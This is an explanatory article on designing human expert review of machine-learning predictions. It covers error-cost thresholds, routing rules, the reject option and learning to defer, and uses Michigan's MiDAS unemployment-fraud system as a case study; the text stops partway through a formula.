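# Human augmentation in machine learning: expert review of predictions after deployment

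## What the principle says and how it differs from full automation

Human augmentation is a principle for designing systems that automate decisions with machine learning, in which software learns from past examples to make predictions. A team that follows it first works out how wrong predictions would affect people, then, where reasonable, arranges for a person to review predictions while the system is in use. The principle comes from the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, a research institute that says it was founded in 2017 and is now called the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety.

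*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "human augmentation" more broadly, for the idea that AI should extend people's abilities, for instance by supporting their judgement and making up for limits of memory and attention. The Institute's principle is narrower, because it concerns wrong predictions and the people who check them. Alejandro Saucedo, the Institute's chief scientist, told the news site BusinessCloud that the principle means automating a percentage of a process and requiring a human for the rest.

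### The two wordings

The earlier wording comes from the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *The Responsible Machine Learning Principles*, a list of eight commitments for technologists who design, develop or maintain systems that learn from data. The first is human augmentation. Sharing4Good's *The 8 machine learning principles* reproduces it as a commitment to "assess the impact of incorrect predictions" and, "when reasonable", to "design systems with human-in-the-loop review processes". Human-in-the-loop means that a person checks or corrects a system's output as part of the process. The AI governance company Monitaur praised the principle in its summary of *The Responsible Machine Learning Principles* (2020), but objected that the Institute allowed the review to be temporary.

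*Human Augmentation by Oversight*, from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, contains the 2026 wording. A team now commits to work out the consequences of "incorrect outputs and automated actions" and to build in human oversight so that the results are safe and match what people intended. The word "actions" extends the principle to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, so nobody can review each of them, but the Institute warns that reviewing none may be negligent in some contexts. It recommends limiting what an agent may do alone and requiring a person's approval for consequential actions. "Oversight" is broader than "review" because it also covers supervision of a whole system.

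The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Nine commitments for responsible AI* drops the qualifier "when reasonable" from the commitment itself, although the Institute's explanation still calls for a human in the loop "where reasonable" when the risk is high. The explanation also ties the principle to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The new commitments address organisations that deploy AI systems, integrate them into products or fine-tune them (adapt an existing model by further training), whereas the older list addressed the individual technologist.

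Neither wording specifies who the reviewer should be. Saucedo writes in *4 principles for responsible AI* that review can involve both technologists and domain experts, meaning people qualified in the subject of the prediction, as distinct from those who build the model. For loans, the domain expert is an underwriter. Saucedo argued to BusinessCloud that a lone data scientist does not have the full picture needed for a decision that could affect people across generations.

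In expert review, a domain expert examines a prediction and can change the resulting decision, before or after it takes effect. The power to change the decision is essential. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a case where that power was missing. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British pupils' grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

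### From a score to an effect on a person

A consumer loan model takes in facts from an application, such as income, debts and repayment history, and returns a score. Suppose the score estimates the probability of default, and one applicant scores 0.14. The score becomes a prediction only when someone sets a cutoff. If the lender treats every score above 0.10 as a predicted default, this applicant is predicted to default. The prediction becomes a decision when the lender acts on it, here by refusing the loan. The decision takes effect when the refusal reaches the applicant, who may lose a house purchase or borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and propose an auditable record that runs from the source data to the effect. Separating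 these stages is useful because errors can occur at any of them, and a person can intervene at any of them.

Even a good model will be wrong about some applicants. Suppose the lender's model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often people actually default. Of 100 applicants with a score of 0.14, about 14 will default and 86 will repay. If the lender refuses all 100, the roughly 86 who would have repaid are false positives, cases where something (here, default) is predicted to be present but is not. An applicant who scores 0.05, gets the loan and defaults is a false negative, a case where it is predicted to be absent but is present. Raising the cutoff for refusal produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The number of each also depends on the base rate, which is how common default is among all the applicants the model sees.

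Real models have further faults, and *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, lists several causes. Models learn correlations that need not hold, as when an image classifier mistakes a dog in snow for a wolf because its training photographs showed wolves in snow. They also extrapolate badly to unfamiliar cases. For example, a train's obstacle detector may recognise adults on the track but miss children if its training data contained no children. Training data also often do not show what would have happened under a different decision. This is a serious problem in lending, because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

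Greater accuracy can also require unacceptable trade-offs. W3C, the web standards body, notes that better predictions in credit scoring might require access to too much personal data.

Model errors do not fall at random, so a lender cannot treat them like breakages in a warehouse. The CMU chapter gives the hypothetical example of an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Most models, once trained, also repeat the same mistake on the same input. According to O'Reilly's *The Human Side of Machine Learning*, the difficulty is that predictions are mostly correct but we usually do not know for which inputs.

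### One loan application, two pipelines

Suppose a nurse leaves a hospital job to work through several agencies. Her earnings haven't fallen, but they now come from four payers, and the lender's software counts only one of them as salary. It gives her a score of 0.14 when it should be 0.06.

In a fully automated pipeline, a prediction becomes a decision or action without a person examining the case. In the nurse's case, the first error is in the income figure the lender recorded, which she could notice if the lender showed it to her. The engineers who maintain the data feed are responsible for its quality and could correct the error, but they have no reason to open her file. The model then produces its score. The data scientists are responsible for the model and can retrain it, but they will notice a problem only if many agency workers turn up among its errors. The credit manager who chose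 the cutoff months ago is responsible for that choice and can change it, but nothing about the cutoff shows that this case is wrong.

Then the software sends the refusal, and no employee has read the application. The nurse is the first person who could notice a mistake in the decision, and she may not know that software made it. She cannot correct it herself. The lender is responsible for the refusal as an institution, and somebody there must reopen the case if she complains.

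The lender now adopts a routing rule, which determines which predictions go to an expert and which take effect without review. Under this rule, an underwriter reviews every predicted default with a score below 0.20 before the lender sends any letter. The underwriter opens the nurse's bank statements, recognises the pattern of agency pay, recalculates her income and approves the loan. This is an override, a reviewer's decision to replace the model's prediction with another.

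The underwriter can notice the error in the data and correct its effect on the decision. The steps in between change little, because the underwriter cannot retrain the model or move the cutoff, and can hardly judge whether 0.14 was the right score for the facts supplied. The French data protection authority CNIL argues in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* that to assess a numerical score and propose another, a person would usually have to reproduce the inference behind it. An underwriter's advantage is mostly in knowing the facts of the case, including facts the model never received.

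Responsibility is harder to assign once a person is involved, because the underwriter answers for the decision on this file but other people shaped it. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Human-in-the-Loop* divides responsibility among the model's provider, the engineers who deploy it and the operators who supervise it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker who introduces automated decisions from the person who oversees them in practice. When something goes wrong, the overseer is easier to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against this "scapegoating" because failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control. It would be unreasonable to hold the underwriter accountable for an error the screen did not show or a cutoff somebody else set.

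The underwriter may still miss the mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced a tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and advises organisations to treat such systems as automated. A lender whose underwriters approve whatever the software proposes has in effect a fully automated pipeline that costs more and takes longer.

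Reviewers may also share the faults of the system they check. EDPS reports a study by Gaudeul and colleagues of 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system mitigated bias and another did not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

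### How much review a decision warrants

Saucedo starts with the manual process as it stood before automation. The team identifies what could go wrong in it, socially, legally or morally, and uses those risks to find the points where a person should step in. The level of human involvement should be proportional to the risk. A system that recommends films can do an individual little harm, because a viewer who dislikes a suggestion can pick another film. It therefore needs less process and less intervention than a system that automates loan approvals, where applicants cannot approve their own loans if they are refused.

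The 2026 text states the same idea as a rule: "the level of automation must follow the consequence, not the capability". A model's good record is therefore not enough to justify removing the reviewer. Saucedo went further in the BusinessCloud interview. He said that a team with no way to bring in a human reviewer should ask whether to automate the process at all, and that if it goes ahead, some form of ethics board needs to approve the use.

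### Forms and timing of review

People can review a system at three levels. In case review, an expert examines individual predictions, as the underwriter does. In supervision, someone watches the system run and can intervene. For example, a credit manager might suspend automatic lending when refusals double within an hour. In aggregate review, a team studies results over a period, such as last quarter's refusals by occupation. Only case review is likely to save the nurse's application, but aggregate review could show that the model refuses agency nurses in general, which an underwriter reading one file would probably miss.

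Engineers often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which corresponds roughly to case review, supervision and full automation. The terms are borrowed from control systems. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) cites a 1957 mention of tying a human operator into the control loop of an airborne navigation computer. The labels specify a person's place in a process, but not what that person knows or has the authority to do.

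The timing of review matters as much as distance. Review before a decision takes effect can prevent harm, which is why EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, but it delays the decision. Review afterwards lets decisions take effect immediately and suits actions that people can reverse. The CMU chapter contrasts a wrong thermostat setting, which a user can quickly correct, with a death in a train collision. A loan refusal falls somewhere between the two, because the lender can reverse it a week later, but by then the house may have gone to another buyer.

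An appeal differs from both because the affected person starts it. For example, an online marketplace that blocks a seller as a suspected bot may let the seller appeal to a human reviewer or upload identity papers. This takes little of reviewers' time, since they see only disputed cases, but it depends on people knowing that a decision was automated and having time to contest it. Appeals also miss errors in a person's favor, such as a wrongly approved loan, because the borrower has no reason to complain.

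### The case for full automation

Organisations usually automate to take people out of the process. The CMU chapter lists lower cost, faster response, higher throughput, less bias and relief from tedious work among the reasons. A fully automated lender can answer an application in seconds, even at midnight. It also applies one standard, whereas two underwriters may disagree about the same file. However, this consistency means a flaw in the model affects every similar applicant.

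High-stakes systems do not always require a human reviewer. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987. Fenced tracks, platform doors and pressure sensors on modern driverless lines protect passengers even if a vision model fails, and they do so faster than a person could.

The more serious argument is that reviewers can make results worse. CNIL recounts a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes in which decision-makers received forecasts of marketing trends. At best they tended to ignore reliable forecasts, and at worst their adjustments degraded them. EDPS also calls it misleading to assume that a human and a machine together outperform either alone.

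Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Two quantities describe a reviewer: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong predictions under review that the expert corrects, and the false-override rate, the share of correct predictions that the expert wrongly changes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 50 are wrong. An underwriter with a catch rate of 60 percent corrects 30 of them. If the same underwriter wrongly changes 4 percent of the 950 correct predictions, that adds 38 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. With a false-override rate of 2 percent it would have fallen to 39. In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

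*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong, an underwriter with the same catch rate corrects 6, and must wrongly change fewer than 6 of the 990 correct ones to reduce the total number of errors. An expert who clearly improves a mediocre model's predictions can therefore worsen an excellent model's, unless the routing rule mainly sends the expert cases where the model is likely to be wrong. The inequality also counts every error as equally bad, although wrongly refusing a nurse a loan and approving a loan that goes unpaid can do different amounts of harm.

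## Working out what a wrong prediction costs

Before an organisation can decide which predictions need expert review, it has to estimate what harm each kind of error does and to whom. In benefit fraud detection, for example, the agency loses money when it misses a fraud, but most of the loss falls on the claimant when it accuses an honest one.

### Tracing an error to a person

The team first lists each way a prediction can be wrong, what the organisation will do as a result, and who will feel the effect. For each entry, it judges how severe the loss is, whether anyone can reverse it, how long the error is likely to go undiscovered, how many people it affects, and who bears the loss.

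Safety engineers in fields such as avionics and nuclear power already have methods for working out the consequences of failures, and CMU recommends them for machine learning. In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts list the ways each component of a system can fail and work out what would follow. They give each failure a row in a table, usually with a numerical score for severity. A hazard and operability study adds guidewords such as "late" and "other than" to help analysts think of failures they would otherwise overlook. For a fraud model, "late" might lead them to consider an accusation that arrives two years after the benefits ended, when the claimant has moved house. "Other than" might lead them to consider a claimant who was overpaid because of a mistake rather than fraud.

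A short version of the table for benefit fraud could look like this:

| Wrong prediction | What the agency does | Who bears the loss | How the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, but the payments were correct | Demands repayment and a penalty | The claimant | The claimant protests, if the letter arrives |
| Fraud, but the overpayment was an honest mistake | Adds a penalty to a real debt | The claimant | Somebody asks how the mistake happened |
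| No fraud, but the claimant lied | Keeps paying | The agency and the benefit fund | A later audit, or never |

Honest mistakes are easy to leave out because a model that sorts claims into "fraud" and "no fraud" has no category for them, but they may be the most common case. Gilman, a benefits-law specialist interviewed for Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, said that most overpayments happen because a worker or an employer fills in a form wrongly.

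Data scientists can estimate from test data how often each error occurs, but they are unlikely to know much about its causes or consequences. A caseworker knows that many employers report wages quarterly, that claimants confuse gross pay with net pay, and that letters to former claimants often come back. Only the claimant knows whether they needed a seized tax refund for rent. An agency that wants this information has to ask for it, and can find people to ask in its own appeal files.

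Tracing the path also guards against counting every model error as a harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, follow errors in medical AI from the model's output through the clinician's response to the patient. They cite a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which reviewers found that a language model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure. A correct prediction can also do harm if the model refers more patients than the specialists can see.

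### The threshold for acting

Once the team has a cost for each error, it can calculate how sure the agency should be before it accuses anyone. The simplest cost matrix assumes that correct decisions cost nothing:

| | Claim is fraudulent | Claim is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Agency accuses | 0 | *C*<sub>FP</sub> |
| Agency does nothing | *C*<sub>FN</sub> | 0 |

Here *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false positive, an accusation against an honest claimant, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of a false negative, a missed fraud. Let *p* be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent. If the agency accuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

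(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

Suppose a missed fraud costs the agency $1,000, and a false accusation costs it $50 in staff time and postage. The threshold is 50 / 1,050, or 4.8 percent, so an agency that counts only its own costs should accuse people even when they are about 95 percent likely to be honest. Suppose a false accusation also does $5,000 of harm to the claimant. Counting that harm raises the cost of a false accusation to $5,050 and the threshold to 5,050 / 6,050, or 83 percent, with no change to the model.

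The formula is reliable only if the scores are well calibrated, and it assumes that every fraud is equally large. If the claim is worth $10,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold falls from 83 to 34 percent. Each threshold also applies to only one action. A letter asking an employer for weekly wage figures is inexpensive and does little harm, so it makes sense at a far lower probability of fraud than an accusation does. Sending the case to a caseworker is another option, and it is worth the expense when the caseworker's answer could change the decision.

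### The effect of the base rate

When fraud is rare, a model can look accurate even though most of its accusations are false. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. Only about 15 percent of the 5,850 flagged claims are fraudulent.

That 15 percent lies between the two thresholds, so whether the agency should accuse everyone the system flags depends on whose costs it counts. If a false accusation costs $50, the agency loses $247,500 on false accusations and $100,000 on the 100 frauds it misses. Without the system it would lose $1 million to missed fraud, so the system appears to save about $650,000. If a false accusation costs $5,050, the total loss is $25.1 million, and Michigan or any other state would do better to switch the system off.

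The base rate can change these results even if the model stays the same. Two in three flags would be correct if 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, but fewer than 2 percent would be correct if only one claim in a thousand were. At that lower rate, accusing everyone flagged would lose money even on the agency's narrow accounting. A vendor's figures from a place with more fraud, or from a test set with an artificially even mix of fraudulent and honest claims, are therefore a poor guide to how many accusations will be wrong locally.

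### How Michigan issued its accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a system of this kind for almost two years. It launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked. Under state law, claimants committed fraud only if they caused an overpayment by making an intentional and material misrepresentation. MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing benefit claims with employers' wage reports.

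The agency asked employers to break down wages week by week, but when an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally over the quarter's 13 weeks. If a worker earned $7,800 in six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, MiDAS would credit the worker with $600 in every week, including the seven for which the worker had truthfully reported no earnings. For one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, the agency found wages of exactly $733.45 in each week from April 5 to June 28, 2014, and charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case shows how the method worked but isn't a clear example of a false accusation.

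When a claim was flagged, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had to say whether they had intentionally given false information, and choose from a list of reasons why they believed the benefits were due. Some answers, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied any intent. If claimants didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the software treated this as proof that they had knowingly deceived the agency, which also led to a finding of intentional fraud.

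Many people had little chance of replying. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. Those who had chosen electronic contact received a generic email that did not mention fraud. When letters came back undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same addresses.

The penalty was twice the overpayment for overpayments under $500 and four times the overpayment above that, with interest of 1 percent a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software sent a demand for payment and arranged for the state and federal governments to divert the person's tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

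An appeal did not always stop the collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, whom the agency billed for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not examine what he had sent until September, when it concluded that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

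### What re-examination found

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then went back over the old ones. An early review of some of them found 93 percent wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The complete results came in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

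| How the agency originally decided | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A reversal meant that the evidence did not support fraud, but the claimant could still have done something wrong. Most people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, without intending to deceive anyone. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. Even so, the agency had imposed a fraud penalty in each of these cases, and it could not justify the penalty in roughly 44,000 of them.

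The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators helped, though the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received different kinds of cases. A 44 percent reversal rate is still very high for decisions in which a person took part.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding $20.8 million. That figure is a poor measure of the harm, because the state had not yet collected from many of the people it accused. Partway through the review, the agency reported that it owed refunds in 13 percent of the reversed cases (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

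Compensation took much longer. Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 the same court ruled that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Attorney General announced a $20 million settlement that October (*State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared it, out of some 40,000 whom the agency believed it had wrongly accused. That comes to about $6,250 each before legal fees.

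Claimants fared less well in a separate federal suit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), in which the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The four plaintiffs still in the case had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took anything from them, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that such procedures were inadequate.

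### Where a caseworker could have stopped the error

Agency staff wrote the fraud rules in MiDAS, which is often cited as a failure of artificial intelligence, and none were learned from data. The rules were "logic trees", chains of if-then questions, which a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into code. In the US District Court's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case is therefore evidence about fully automated pipelines, not about how often trained models err. Anyone who read the rules could have seen that they treated people who didn't respond as guilty. MiDAS may even be a favourable example, since a learned model can contain an equally bad rule that nobody can read.

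A caseworker with time and authority could have intervened at several points. Before any accusation, they could have asked the employer for weekly wages or declined to rely on an average. When no reply came, a phone call might have been enough. In 15 percent of the reversals in the agency's interim figures, staff had contacted the claimant and learned something new. The finding required someone to judge intent, which MiDAS could not do. Before collection, a caseworker could have held Bauserman's refund until someone had read his protest.

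But staff did work on many cases. The interim figures cover only cases with some staff involvement, and in 72 percent of the reversals the original finding had relied on averaged wages. Employees had left the average in place. They were applying the same logic trees as the software, so their involvement added little.

Michelle Davison's case shows how this could happen. An employee opened an investigation in October 2014, and the agency sent a questionnaire to an address she had probably already left. The next letter it sent there came back. In December she phoned with a new address, a homeless shelter in Flint, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it found her guilty of fraud. An examiner later swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved it. Davison admitted that she did not check her post consistently. She won a late appeal in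 2017.

Cases like hers make it hard to say how much of the process was automatic. According to the agency's 2017 figures, the computer program made 64 percent of the findings, while the court cites an agency estimate that about 15 percent might have been automatic in the sense used in an earlier lawsuit. The answer depends on whether an employee counts as having decided a file if they opened it and software then closed it within seconds.

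Some people at the agency understood how much harm a false accusation does before MiDAS existed. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, noticed that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it "too punitive on the claimant". CSG saw this reluctance as a culture to reverse, but it also reflected expert knowledge about the size of *C*<sub>FP</sub>. To its credit, the firm recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But under its plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software.

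Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. Geskey was a defendant, which is a reason to treat his testimony with caution. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director who finally switched off the automatic findings, said she did so because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Both accounts appear in a 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

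### Harms that resist pricing

Several of the consequences in Michigan have no obvious dollar value. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists foreclosed homes, repossessed vehicles and people who could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. The state can return a tax refund with interest, but it cannot easily return a house that now belongs to someone else. A false accusation of fraud is also a wrong even if the accused loses no money, and reasonable people will disagree about how to value it.

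A team can often avoid estimating the cost of a wrong prediction by calculating the break-even cost instead. In the base-rate example, accusing everyone who is flagged prevents $900,000 of fraud but produces 4,950 false accusations, so it breaks even only if each false accusation costs $182 or less. The team can be confident that the true cost is higher than that without knowing exactly what it is.

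Where even a rough figure seems wrong, an organisation can set a fixed limit that applies whatever the result of the cost calculation. The US Department of Labor did this when it told Michigan in September 2015 that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". Michigan's agency replied that it could find no such restriction in the regulations. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. An agency can also set its own limits, such as not seizing money while a protest is open, or not finding intent before someone has spoken to the claimant. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals set such limits before deployment, each with a named person responsible and a planned response, such as suspending the model. They concede that there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

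One objection is that a fixed limit also puts a cost on false accusations, but implicitly. If an agency refuses to accuse anyone below 95 percent probability, it acts as if a false accusation were 19 times as bad as a missed fraud, or $19,000 in the example. This is true for any single case, but the fixed limit stays at 95 percent however much money is involved, while the cost formula's limit changes with the size of the claim. For a $10,000 claim, the formula permits an accusation at 34 percent, when the claimant is about twice as likely to be honest as not.

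Limits that are too strict can also cause losses by letting fraud and overpayments through. Bridge Michigan reported on an audit that estimated the same agency had paid $10.2 billion during the pandemic to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. If every flag must wait for one of too few caseworkers, improper payments continue and honest claimants may wait longer for their money. Fixed limits are therefore better reserved for the steps that are hardest to undo, such as making a finding of fraud or seizing money, while the cost calculation governs inexpensive, reversible steps such as asking an employer for weekly wages.

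## Choosing which predictions an expert reviews

Once an organisation has estimated what its wrong decisions cost, it can calculate whether a particular case is worth an expert's time. This depends on how likely the prediction is to be wrong and how often the expert would change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### The value of one review

Let *e* be the probability that the prediction in a case is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision of either kind, and *r* the cost of one review. As before, *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. If the prediction is wrong, the expert corrects it with probability *c*, so review saves *e* × *c* × *L* on average. If the prediction is right, the expert spoils it with probability *f*, which costs (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* on average. Review pays when

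*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* + *r*.

Dividing by *L* and collecting the terms in *e* gives

*e* > (*f* + *r*/*L*) / (*c* + *f*).

Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 loan decisions a month and 400 of them are wrong, in the sense that the lender would have decided differently with the right facts. A wrong decision costs $2,000 and a review costs $30. Underwriters catch 70 percent of the errors they see and spoil 2 percent of the correct decisions. The break-even error probability is (0.02 + 0.015) / 0.72, or 4.9 percent. The average decision has an error probability of only 4 percent, so reviewing everything loses money:

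| Policy | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 400 | $0 |
| Review everything | 280 | 192 | 312 | −$124,000 |
| Review the 1,000 least certain, of which 250 are wrong | 175 | 15 | 240 | $290,000 |
| Review 1,000 at random, of which 40 are wrong | 28 | 19 | 391 | −$12,400 |

Reading a tenth of the files leaves fewer errors than reading all of them. The other 9,000 decisions contain only 150 errors, and underwriters who read them would correct 105 of those but introduce 177 new ones.

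The lender should keep reviewing files until the error probability of the next case falls to 4.9 percent, rather than stop at a round number such as 1,000. After the first 1,000 files, reviewing another 1,000 gains a further $16,400 if 60 of those decisions are wrong, but loses $12,400 if only 40 are.

### High stakes and unequal losses

High stakes alone don't justify expert review, because a larger *L* makes the cost of the underwriter's time less important but also makes the underwriter's mistakes more expensive. However large *L* becomes, the break-even probability never falls below *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is 2.8 percent in the example. If the false-override rate were 3 percent, reviewing all 10,000 decisions would correct 280 errors and add 288, and a larger *L* would increase the loss from reviewing them.

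When a mistake would cost a lender $200,000 and the prediction has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an ordinary review saves $1,400 on average by catching errors but costs $3,960 in false overrides and $30 in time. The lender could instead require a second underwriter to agree before anyone overrides the model. If this raises the cost of a review to $200, cuts the false-override rate to 0.2 percent and leaves the catch rate unchanged, each review saves about $800 on balance. High stakes are therefore a good reason to pay for a more careful review. This qualifies the Institute's rule that the consequences of a decision should determine how far it is automated, because an ordinary review of a high-stakes decision can be worse than none.

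The formula includes only outcomes. An applicant may want a person to read the file even if that makes a mistake slightly more likely, and the law may require human review.

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. When an underwriter reviews a refusal, the mistake to correct is a false positive, but the mistake the underwriter might introduce is a false negative. Using the costs *C*<sub>FP</sub> and *C*<sub>FN</sub> from the fraud example, reviewing a refusal pays when

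*e* > (*f* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> + *r*) / (*c* × *C*<sub>FP</sub> + *f* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

For an approval, the two costs change places. If a wrong refusal costs the lender $1,000 in lost profit and a wrong approval costs it $8,000, reviewing a refusal is worthwhile only if the refusal is at least 22 percent likely to be wrong, whereas reviewing an approval is worthwhile at 0.9 percent. Underwriters would spend most of their time looking for bad loans and would review few refusals. If the lender also counts $5,000 of harm to a wrongly refused applicant, the thresholds become 4.4 percent for refusals and 2.6 percent for approvals. Like the threshold for accusing a claimant, these thresholds depend heavily on whose losses the organisation counts.

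### The reject option

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. A model with a reject option can decline to predict, which leaves the case to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

Chow's rule sets a fixed cost for rejecting a case, expressed as a fraction *d* of the cost of an error. The model should reject a case whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − *d*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If *p* is the probability of default, the model predicts default when *p* is above 1 − *d*, predicts repayment when *p* is below *d*, and rejects everything in between. With *d* at 0.2, the model sends an applicant with a 30 percent chance of default to a person and predicts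 that an applicant with a 10 percent chance will repay.

Chow's rule is the review formula for an expert who never makes a mistake. If *c* is 1 and *f* is 0, review is worthwhile when *e* > *r*/*L*, so *d* is the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. Under this rule, the lender would review every decision with less than 98.5 percent confidence. Allowing for the underwriters' mistakes lowers the threshold to 95.1 percent, so a lender that assumed they were infallible would send them too many cases.

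Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. The paper's test used remote-sensing images. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) presents a method for organisations that cannot estimate the cost of each error. The method limits the rejection rate for each class separately, so it does not require those costs.

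### Learning to defer

Both Chow's rule and the lender's calculation assume that the expert is equally good at every case. But files that are hard for a model may also be hard for an underwriter. Suppose that among the 1,000 least certain files, underwriters catch only 30 percent of the errors and wrongly change 10 percent of the correct decisions. They would then correct 75 errors and introduce 75 new ones, and the lender would have spent $30,000 without reducing the number of errors.

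Learning to defer trains a model to take the expert's weaknesses into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it with the example of a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it is better to use the model's uncertain prediction. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. Madras and colleagues also proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's expected loss is the same for every case.

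Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective in a general form. For a case with facts *x*, let *s*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it uses the model's prediction. Let *w*<sub>model</sub> be 1 if the model's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define *w*<sub>expert</sub> in the same way for the expert's answer. When all errors cost the same, training aims to minimise the average of

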